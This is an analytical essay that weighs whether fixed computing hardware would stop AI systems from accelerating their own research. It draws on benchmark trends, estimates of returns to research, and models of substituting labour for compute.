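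If AI companies slow development for safety reasons, it will be harder to tell whether hardware would have stopped them anyway. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for such a slowdown in September 2026, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him.

Dettmers also claimed that steady progress takes exponentially growing resources, and the past year is compatible with this. The ECI rose in a straight line while the training compute of leading models was growing about fivefold a year. Epoch AI, which expects scaling to continue, describes progress in similar terms. In a report on AI in 2030 that Google DeepMind commissioned, it concluded that exponentially larger investments can bring large advances and that the likely bottlenecks are surmountable. Dettmers and Epoch AI disagree mainly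 about how long people can keep paying for the growing resources and how much they will get in return.

### How much of the growth came from hardware

High scores show what present hardware can do. They don't show that progress would continue on a fixed stock of chips, because the stock was growing the whole time. A rough calculation separates the contributions:

growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in performance per dollar × growth in algorithmic efficiency

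Training compute grew fivefold a year. Better performance per dollar contributed a factor of about 1.49, and the remaining factor of 3.4 came mostly from higher spending, along with longer training runs. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every nine months, as in the GPT-2 comparison, it grows 2.5-fold a year, and effective compute grows about 12.5-fold. Measured in doublings, spending and longer training runs account for 48% of that growth, algorithms for 36% and better chips for 16%.

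If the ECI follows effective compute and a company had to stop adding chips today, algorithms alone would raise its models' scores by about 5 points a year instead of 14. This estimate is only illustrative, because the efficiency figure behind it comes from predicting text and may miss gains from reasoning. Algorithms might also improve more slowly without new chips to test them on, or faster if AI systems took over the research. But the estimate shows why a sceptic can accept every benchmark result above and still hold the speed claim.

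### Why a straight line is not an explosion

The time horizon doubles with every five-point rise in ECI, so a constant ECI slope means it doubles at regular intervals. In an explosion, the slope would have to keep rising, from 14 points a year to 20, then 30 and so on. The slope rose once, when reasoning models arrived, but has stayed about the same since.

At a steady 14 points a year, AI capabilities would rise by 56 points in four years. That is about eleven doublings of the time horizon, which would multiply it by more than 2,000. AI might therefore become able to take over research even if its progress doesn't accelerate first. Progress after that would depend on whether the automated researchers could make capabilities grow faster.

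There is some evidence that AI capabilities have begun to grow faster at one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examined Anthropic's own version of the index, which includes scores for unreleased models. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the change to AI's help with research and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

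The evidence has several weaknesses. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR itself says that the index favours easily checked tasks and that growth may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's visible gain came from catching up with its rivals. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the acceleration seriously but grants that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace.

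Growth figures for the whole industry can also mislead, because the total can accelerate even if no company does. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined rate rose as Anthropic became a larger part of the total. The capability trend across several companies' best models can steepen for the same reason when a fast-improving company takes the lead.

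### Whether a 50% success rate is good enough

The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that success half the time is a low bar. He regards reliability as the main problem with current AI, and a 50% horizon gives little information about it. The horizon can depend heavily on the success rate required. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR first put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success but only 27 minutes for 80%. Fitting the earlier formula to these two numbers gives b ≈ 0.58, and the horizon at 90% success would then be about seven minutes.

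METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. If so, requiring 80% reliability delays each milestone but doesn't prevent it. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon is 10.7 times its 80% horizon, a gap of 3.4 doublings, or about 14 months of progress at one doubling every four months. The gap varies between models. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about 4 hours, roughly a quarter of the lowest plausible value for its 50% horizon.

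METR's results for GPT-5 show that retrying after a failure would help an automated researcher less than it would if attempts were independent. With an independent 50% chance of success on each attempt, four attempts would succeed 94% of the time. But on tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. Repeated attempts could help only with the remaining third, so they would raise the success rate to about two-thirds at most. They would also use more inference compute, and someone would have to recognise the successful attempt.

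### Clean tests and messy work

A second group of objections concerns the tasks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that they are too artificial to show much about real work, citing METR's own list of how the two differ. Every task can be scored automatically. No task involves working with or against other agents, few require the careful use of a limited resource, and few punish a single mistake. Witkin also objects that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks.

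*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* takes the objection further, arguing that general intelligence is more than a large set of skills that a system has learned inefficiently, and that larger models will not fix the inefficiency. This argument has some support from a test that Epoch AI introduced in July 2026, in which AI systems struggled to get better at a complex board game with experience.

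METR's tests cover a narrow range of tasks, which is a more serious problem for claims about AGI than for claims about automated AI research. An automated AI researcher needs to be good at software and machine learning, which METR does test, but it could be very bad at most other jobs. The tests are also less messy than real research, and this limitation is harder to set aside because research is full of unclear goals and results that nobody can score automatically.

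METR tried to get closer to research with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1% and 1.5% faster, and two older models made no real progress. The best agents' gains were real but small for the money, since human contributors needed about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1%, by an estimate METR considers very uncertain.

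Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google have published on how often their models succeed at employees' tasks of different lengths. He estimates the horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, at about nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Horizons estimated from the ECI are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Naam also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

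Part of the gap arises because METR measures a task's length by timing professionals who are new to the problem. A specialist who knows the project might be up to ten times faster, but dividing OpenAI's 33-fold gap by ten still leaves a factor of about three. The slow growth matters more than the gap, because a constant gap would only add a fixed delay, while a growing one would make the benchmark trend a poor guide to when AI can automate research. Five months at one company is too short to settle this, but it is among the best evidence the sceptics have.

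These results show that AI systems can't yet take over AI research, but they don't show that hardware is the reason. A model that fails because it misreads an unclear request may need different training, and nothing in the data from OpenAI or Google suggests that it needs a new kind of chip. More compute might also help, so the results don't show how much hardware an automated researcher will need.

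### Fast and slow forecasts

Forecasters who looked at this evidence in 2026 reached very different dates, partly because they were forecasting different things. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios of rapid AI progress, is among those who expect faster progress. According to Naam, in its original *AI 2027* scenario, AI could complete software tasks that take people months by late 2026, and tasks that take them more than a year by the end of 2027. In their April 2026 update, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and a colleague estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people, doubles every 4 to 4.5 months.

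In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. The median date for AGI was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The experts' median probability that most of the panel will agree by then that AGI has arrived was 80%. To count as AGI, an AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and AI could take over AI research years before it met that standard. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

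The choice of measure and growth rate matters more than any of these headline dates when judging whether an explosion could happen by 2030. The table gives estimates of when AI would reach a time horizon of one working month, about 167 hours.

| Starting point | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's tasks at 50% success: 16 hours in early 2026 | mid-2027 | early 2028 |
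| METR's tasks at 80% success: 4 hours in early 2026 | end of 2027 | spring 2029 |
| OpenAI's real tasks at 80% success: 16 minutes in October 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |

On METR's tasks, horizons would reach one month well before the end of 2030, even at the slower growth rate. On OpenAI's own work, they would reach one month by then only if they doubled about every five months or faster, and Naam's figures suggest that horizons on this work have recently grown more slowly than the benchmark trend. All these dates assume that growth continues at a constant rate, which probably requires compute to keep growing too. A one-month horizon also would not guarantee that AI could run a research programme.

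## Whether software can improve itself on fixed hardware

Suppose an AI company cannot get any more chips, but its models can do all of its research. The models can still look for better algorithms. When they find one, the company can run more copies on the same chips or train a more capable model, which strengthens the research force that looks for the next improvement. According to premise 4 of the hardware argument, this loop would stop too early to matter.

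The loop would at least begin with many automated researchers, because training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the chips needed to train a leading model could run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second, and they expected the number to reach many millions within a few years. Each copy may do much less work than a human researcher, though. If the first automated researchers need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

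### When progress speeds up and when it fades

Eth and Davidson use a hypothetical company to show what decides the outcome. The company starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. The easiest ideas are now gone, so the next doubling takes more papers.

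Suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before. The second doubling then takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months. The third takes 18, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. But if each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the one before, the second takes a month and a half and the third about five weeks.

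Research gets harder in both cases. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce, so progress speeds up if the work needed for the next doubling grows by less than a factor of two. The return to research puts this in one number. It is the number of doublings of efficiency gained for each doubling of research effort, counting all the research done so far. In the slowing case, research effort has to triple for efficiency to double. Tripling is 1.58 doublings, so the return is 1 ÷ 1.58, or 0.63. In the accelerating case it is 1 ÷ 0.58, or 1.7. In general, if r is the return to research,

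next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(1/r − 1)

The table applies this to a company whose first doubling takes a month.

| Return to research | First five doubling times (days) | Time to a 32-fold improvement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | 300 days |
| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 150 days |
| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 8, 5 | 74 days |

With a return of 0.7, progress gradually slows, but the software still becomes 32 times as effective in ten months. Eth and Davidson think this is roughly as fast as AI capacity grows today from chips and software combined. A return below 1 therefore rules out self-sustaining acceleration on fixed hardware, but not a year of very rapid progress just after AI takes over the research.

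A return above 1 can't last forever. There must be some best possible software for any stock of chips, and the return falls to zero as researchers approach it. Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect that limit to be just above the ability of the first automated researchers.

### Diminishing returns and complexity

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks diminishing returns make an explosion unlikely. The *Summary* of his paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* gives the example of drug research, where a billion dollars produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. He expects AI research to follow the same pattern and points out that even a small decline in productivity becomes large over many rounds of self-improvement.

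A commenter on the summary replied that progress can accelerate even if each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last, as long as the AI researchers' output grows faster than the difficulty. This seems right. Drug research is also an imperfect comparison, because a more efficient AI model lets a company run more AI researchers, while a new drug does not produce more drug researchers. Thorstad's evidence shows that returns diminish, which Eth and Davidson already assume in both of their cases. He would need to show that they diminish fast enough to rule out acceleration.

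He also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess, Go and protein folding. But a linear gain in a test score can mean an exponential gain in useful work. For example, the time horizon doubles with every five points on Epoch AI's index, the ECI. The loop depends on how much each extra point helps research.

Naam reaches a similar conclusion in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, where he argues that designing a mind twice as intelligent is probably more than twice as hard. If such a mind did exactly twice as much research, his guess would put the return below 1. The writer Gwern Branwen responds to arguments from complexity in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. He points out that results about computational complexity usually concern exact solutions to the hardest cases of a problem, whereas an AI system can use approximations or solve an easier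 version. Complexity theory does not determine how hard it is to improve an AI model, so the return has to be estimated from data.

### Estimates of the return

Eth and Davidson use human researchers' decades of improving algorithms as a guide to what AI researchers would achieve. In image recognition, efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of research effort, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for other fields range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. These figures leave out some kinds of progress, such as better ways of using a model after its initial training, so Eth and Davidson raise their estimate for AI software to between 1 and 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because the human researchers had increasing computing power.

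Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden make the adjustments one at a time in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025).

| Adjustment | Return to research |
| --- | --- |
| Start from the data on image recognition | 1.4 |
| Count the greater ability of larger models | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after initial training | 4 |
| Allow for experimental compute that no longer grows | 3 |
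| Remove gains that came from working at ever larger scale | 1.7 |
| Allow for easy ideas running out by 2030 | 1.2 |

The final figure is above 1 only because of the two upward adjustments, which together nearly triple the estimate. The first assumes that a doubling of training efficiency, spent on a larger model, is worth about two doublings of the number of copies. Small machine-learning experiments suggest 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5, but neither closely resembles an AI model doing AI research. With only the first two downward adjustments, the return would be about 0.6. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge great uncertainty and use a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

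They put this range into a simulation that holds computing hardware constant and begins once AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They assume that this speeds up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8, and that software can improve by a further 6 to 16 factors of ten before it reaches its limits. In about 60% of the runs, software alone produced at least three years' worth of recent AI progress within one year, and in about 20% it produced at least ten years' worth.

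Three years of progress in one year is not necessarily an explosion. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so three years of overall progress equals six years of software progress. The median initial speed-up of 8 would be enough to achieve that in a year without any acceleration. Much of the headline result therefore comes from the assumed jump when AI takes over the research, and less from the feedback loop. The percentages also depend on ranges that Davidson and Houlden chose largely by judgement, and Forethought warns readers not to put much faith in the exact numbers.

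Retraining could also slow self-improvement, because training a leading model takes months and each new generation of AI systems doing the research might have to wait for it. Eth and Davidson reply that a company can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If algorithms became 30 times as efficient, it could train a model in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute. A version of the simulation that includes retraining gave similar overall results. So retraining would probably only delay the process, unless each generation needed so much extra training that the runs could not get shorter.

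All of these estimates hold hardware fixed, but a company with valuable automated researchers would add more if it could. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* describes a second loop, in which AI raises economic output and the extra output pays for more research. That loop could help sustain an explosion even if the return to software research were somewhat below 1, but it is slower than improving software directly.

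### How fast algorithms are improving

The return to research is hard to estimate partly because nobody knows how fast algorithms are improving. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. For initial training alone, Anson Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that the compute needed for a language model of given ability fell by a factor of three each year, while Hans Gundlach and colleagues found yearly gains of 1.5-fold for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. When the later stages of development are included, Parker Whitfill and colleagues put the yearly gain at 3.5-fold, and a 2026 estimate by Ho puts it at tenfold.

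These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. An estimate based on text prediction, for example, misses most of the gain from teaching a finished model to reason. The estimates also depend on model size, because some algorithms help large models much more than small ones. Data on training compute has also been scarce since 2024, so outsiders have to guess how much compute was used.

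Other estimates measure the cost of running a model, which determines how many AI researchers can run on a fixed stock of chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that the price of a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test. Most of that fall came from cheaper chips, changes in companies' profit margins, and developers using more compute in training to get small models that cost less to run, rather than from better algorithms. For openly available models on a test of graduate-level science questions, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that algorithms alone cut the cost of running them by a factor of 3.2 a year (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8).

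The lowest estimate measures something different, which is how much algorithms would have improved without larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues attribute almost all of a nearly 7,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 to changes whose benefit grows with scale. The other changes account for a factor of about 2.6 over the whole period, or 9% a year. If that were the right figure for fixed hardware, the return to research would be far below 1.

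### Whether the loop is already strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues used some of these figures to check whether the feedback loop can already sustain itself. Their condition is

return to research × growth in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of efficiency > 1

The calculation uses logarithms, so one unit of efficiency is a 2.72-fold improvement. In Epoch AI's data, an improvement of that size adds about 6.5 ECI points, or 4.5 points for each doubling. Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency was tripling every year while companies were also roughly tripling their staff and chips. The loop then sustains itself if

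growth in research effort per ECI point > 1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

Each extra ECI point therefore has to make research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

Anthropic has not published a measurement like that, but Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate from a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI for programmers. By spring 2026, engineers at Anthropic said in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. If the whole fourfold gain came from those 16 points, each point was worth

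4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or about 9%. At 15% per point, 16 points would have made research more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but that it seems to be getting stronger and could become strong enough in the near future.

The fourfold figure is probably too high. People often overestimate how much AI helps them, and writing code faster does not speed up the rest of the research equally. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of between 1.4-fold and twofold. A twofold gain over 16 points would be only about 4% per point.

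However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise in the benefit per point. If the first eight points had brought no benefit and the last eight the whole fourfold gain, each of the last eight would have brought a 19% gain, above the threshold. Nobody has shown that this happened, but Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit per point has been increasing.

The threshold also depends on the estimate of algorithmic progress. The next table repeats the calculation for the other estimates, again assuming that research effort triples each year.

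| Yearly gain in efficiency | What it covers | Return to research | Gain needed per ECI point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5-fold | Initial training, small models | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | Initial training, largest models | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | Initial training, language models | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All stages | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | All stages | 2.1 | 7% |

The engineers' 9% is enough if algorithms improve tenfold a year, but too little for every other row of the table. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. If so much extra AI labour has not made algorithms improve faster, the return is lower than the table suggests. The calculation shows what the companies would need to measure, but it can't settle whether the loop has passed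 the threshold.

### When some of the work still needs people

Most of these calculations treat research as one quantity, as if enough weak researchers could replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The paper therefore separates progress in capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, which is the amount of research a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks.

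If some tasks still need people, those tasks limit the whole, however cheap and fast the AI becomes. With unlimited AI labour, the most that research can grow, relative to what the people could do alone, is

maximum growth = (1 ÷ share of tasks that need people)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how far more of one task can make up for less of another. Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks. If every project needs all tasks in fixed proportions (σ = 0), the staff can concentrate on the remaining 10% and get at most ten times as much done. Tadepalli uses σ = 0.61, taken from an economic model of automation. At that value, plentiful AI work can partly make up for scarce human work, and the limit rises to about 370 times. The limit depends heavily on σ, and no direct estimate of σ exists.

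Improving capability without efficiency also fails to sustain acceleration, because each newly automated task has to share the same chips, which spreads the AI labour more thinly. Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each kind of progress. As with the return to research, the threshold is 1, and progress accelerates only if both returns are above it.

Tadepalli estimates the return for capability from METR's time horizons. The lengths of METR's tasks suggest that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that still needs people. Horizons have doubled every 131 days, and Tadepalli credits a little under half of that growth to software. This gives a return of 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.6 to 8.2. For efficiency, the central estimate of the return is 1.07, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.5.

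Both returns were above 1 in 49% of simulations with randomly chosen inputs. Tadepalli stresses that this figure only reflects how the published estimates vary and is not a probability. Efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80% of the simulations. An accurate figure for efficiency alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than accurate figures for all the other inputs together.

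The capability estimate may be too optimistic, because it assumes that horizons on METR's tidy tasks grow as fast as horizons on real research. Naam's figures for OpenAI suggest that they don't. But the margin for error is large, since with Tadepalli's other central values, the capability return would stay above 1 unless horizons took longer than about 15 months to double. More importantly, the model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so it can show only whether AI labour could sustain the acceleration if experiments were no obstacle.

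### What AI already does in AI research

Companies report that AI does a growing share of their research. According to Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*, Claude writes 70% to 90% of the code that Anthropic uses to develop future models. The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research, since people may still choose the problems, check the code and interpret the results.

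Anthropic's newer index covers more of the process. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026), Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright divided the company's model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic says Claude "led" 26% of the work under human supervision in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The company used its own models to make the ratings and has not published the task list or the individual scores.

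Tadepalli's formula gives a rough estimate that if AI did that 26% of the work entirely alone, research could grow by a factor of at most 1.35 when tasks must be done in fixed proportions, or about 2.2 when σ is 0.61. METR found that capabilities at Anthropic have been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, which is between these limits. The comparison is loose, because people still supervise the work that Claude leads and Claude also helps with the rest. Still, the two figures are consistent with a real speed-up from partial automation, which need not become self-sustaining.

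OpenAI and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, publicly aimed to have an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had reached the first goal. It defines the intern as a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), reports that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Such an intern does much of the work of research, but people still do the parts that are the bottleneck in Tadepalli's model.

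Some evidence suggests that AI is getting better at those parts too. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test in which Anthropic compared Claude with human researchers at deciding what to do next in a research project. Claude models from 2025 made the better choice about half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Choosing a good next step is closer to what researchers call taste than writing code is, but it is a much smaller task than planning a research programme.

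The results on sustained research are worse. In METR's NanoGPT test, AI agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements for longer. This is a problem for the feedback loop, which depends on additional AI labour continuing to produce results. If additional copies soon stop finding improvements, the company has to wait for a better model, and running the current one more efficiently doesn't help much.

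AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. Suppose two processes each account for half of the computation in training, and AI nearly eliminates the computation needed for one of them. Training becomes about twice as efficient, but improving that process further saves almost no more computation. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", especially in work whose results a program can check quickly, such as making code run faster. A few months of rapid gains at one company would therefore be weak evidence that the acceleration will continue.

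Some people inside the companies nevertheless expect full automation soon. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark puts the chance at 60% or more that an AI system could plausibly build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. He sees more of Anthropic's research than outsiders do, but he also has a stake in the company's success. The automation he forecasts would refute the level claim but leave the speed claim open. METR asked experts and superforecasters about speed more directly in August 2025. The experts gave a median chance of 20%, and the superforecasters 8%, that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Those forecasts came before the coding agents of 2026, and both groups might give higher numbers now.

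## Whether AI research runs short of computing power

A researcher who thinks of a better way to train a neural network usually has to train one to find out whether the idea works. Automated researchers would have to do the same, and a million of them could produce ideas far faster than a fixed stock of chips could test them. This is the strongest form of premise 4. A sceptic can accept that AI may do all the thinking and that much better software is possible, and still expect slow progress because experiments would have to wait for chips.

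Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, ask how much faster AI would advance if a million AI systems, each better than the best human researchers, all worked on it. They point out that the usual models have no limit on how much research can happen at once, so these models predict almost instant progress if the number of researchers grows fast enough. But even an infinite number of top researchers would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

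### What AI companies spend on experiments

Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its computing budget in 2024. According to documents OpenAI had shown to investors, it spent $3 billion on training compute and $1 billion on research compute, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which doubles the research figure and brings the total for research and development to about $5 billion. It estimated that the final training runs, which produced the models OpenAI released, cost about $500 million altogether, a tenth of the $5 billion. The main one, for GPT-4.5, probably used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for three to five and a half months.

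The pattern is similar at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the final runs' share of that spending at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. Only MiniMax's figure fits the idea that companies behind the leaders might need fewer experiments because they can copy what already works.

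Some of the other 80% to 90% paid for generating training data and for models that the companies never released, so experiments received only part of it. These percentages are also shares of spending, and experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the FLOP actually performed is lower.

AI companies spend heavily on experiments, which suggests that they could not get the same results just by thinking harder. But they set those budgets when all the thinking came from human researchers, who are scarce and expensive, so the budgets show the best mix of labour and compute at those prices. The effect of making research labour almost free depends on how well labour can replace compute.

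### How far researchers can replace chips

The measure is again the elasticity of substitution, σ, but between compute and labour instead of between research tasks. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers, companies use σ% more compute per researcher. If σ is 0, research needs the two in fixed proportions, as a taxi company needs one driver per taxi on the road. If σ is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, a given stock of chips limits how fast research can go, however much labour there is.

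The standard formula is the constant-elasticity production function:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is the speed of research, K is experimental compute, L is research labour and γ is the weight given to compute. Let K and L both equal 1 today, so F is also 1. Suppose K stays at 1, the inputs have equal weights and AI labour grows without limit.

With σ = 0.5, the formula becomes F = 1 ÷ (½ + ½L⁻¹). As L grows, ½L⁻¹ approaches zero, so F approaches 2. With σ = 0.83 (5/6, rounded), the formula becomes F = (½ + ½L^(−1/5))⁻⁵, which approaches 2⁵, or 32. The table gives the speed of research for these and two other elasticities.

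| Elasticity | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 | Labour × 1,000,000 | Unlimited labour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |

The rows still differ little with ten times the labour, so a company could automate a good part of its research, see it speed up two- or threefold, and not know which row applied to it.

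In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson sets out the bottleneck argument in order to answer it. He reports that researchers at Epoch AI borrowed an elasticity of 0.7, estimated for labour and capital in American factories, and concluded that a software explosion would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold.

The maximum speed limits how fast effective compute can grow. By the earlier rough estimate, effective compute now grows about 12.5-fold a year, of which algorithms contribute 2.5-fold. If the chips stay the same and algorithms improve twice as fast, it grows 2.5², or about sixfold, a year, which is slower than now. If algorithms improve five times as fast, it grows almost a hundredfold a year, equal to a little under two years of progress at the recent rate. So premise 4 is right if the elasticity is 0.5 and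 close to right at 0.7. At 0.83 it probably fails, unless diminishing returns set in first.

The maximum also depends on the equal weights. If companies spend efficiently, γ equals compute's share of research spending, which Ho and Whitfill guess is between 59% and 75%. Setting γ to two-thirds lowers the maximum at σ = 0.83 from 32 to 7.6.

Fixed compute still slows research at an elasticity of exactly 1, which implies no maximum research speed. With the same two-thirds weight on compute, research speed grows only as the cube root of labour, so a company needs eight times as many researchers to double it. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this divides the return to research by three, which puts all their estimates below 1, the level needed for self-sustaining acceleration. Davidson and Houlden lowered their figure from 4 to 3 to allow for fixed experimental compute, and arrived at a return of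 1.2. Dividing by three at that step instead would have given about 0.5.

### Evidence from four companies

Factories are a poor guide to AI research, so Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from AI companies themselves. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If each company chose the cheapest mix of researchers and compute for the research it wanted to do, then

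log(compute per employee) = σ × log(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period. The slope of the line through the data is the elasticity, which measures how strongly the companies responded to that change.

Their second version of the calculation counts experiments instead of raw compute. Useful experiments may have to grow as the largest models do, so Whitfill and Wu measured how many frontier-size runs a company's research compute could support. The two versions gave opposite answers, even when the sample or the method changed, except that calculating compute prices differently put both estimates below 1.

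| Data used | σ, counting raw compute | σ, counting frontier experiments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

An elasticity can't be negative, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Taken at face value, the second column means extra researchers don't help without extra frontier-sized experiments.

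A simplified example shows why the versions give different results. Suppose the price of a FLOP falls tenfold while the largest training run grows a hundredfold, and companies shift their spending from staff to compute. Raw compute is then ten times cheaper, but one frontier-sized experiment costs ten times more. If companies need raw compute, they are spending more on an input that has become cheaper, so compute looks like a good substitute for staff. If they need frontier-sized experiments, they are spending more on an input that has become more expensive, which suggests that they can't do without it.

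Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the versions. The first has better data. But if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result, and doing so changed the result completely.

I would add weight to neither column.

One reasonable change in how Whitfill and Wu calculated prices lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold of 1. The second estimate has a more serious problem, because it relies on an assumed figure for research compute. No outsider has yearly figures, so they set research compute at one-third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds constant the number of frontier-sized experiments that a company can run, so the estimate depends on how staff numbers changed. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the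 ratio changed over time.

The ratio does seem to change. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was set to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even though the final training run for its new flagship model was smaller than the previous model's. The study also counts employees without regard to ability, so it can't show what smarter or faster researchers would do with the same chips.

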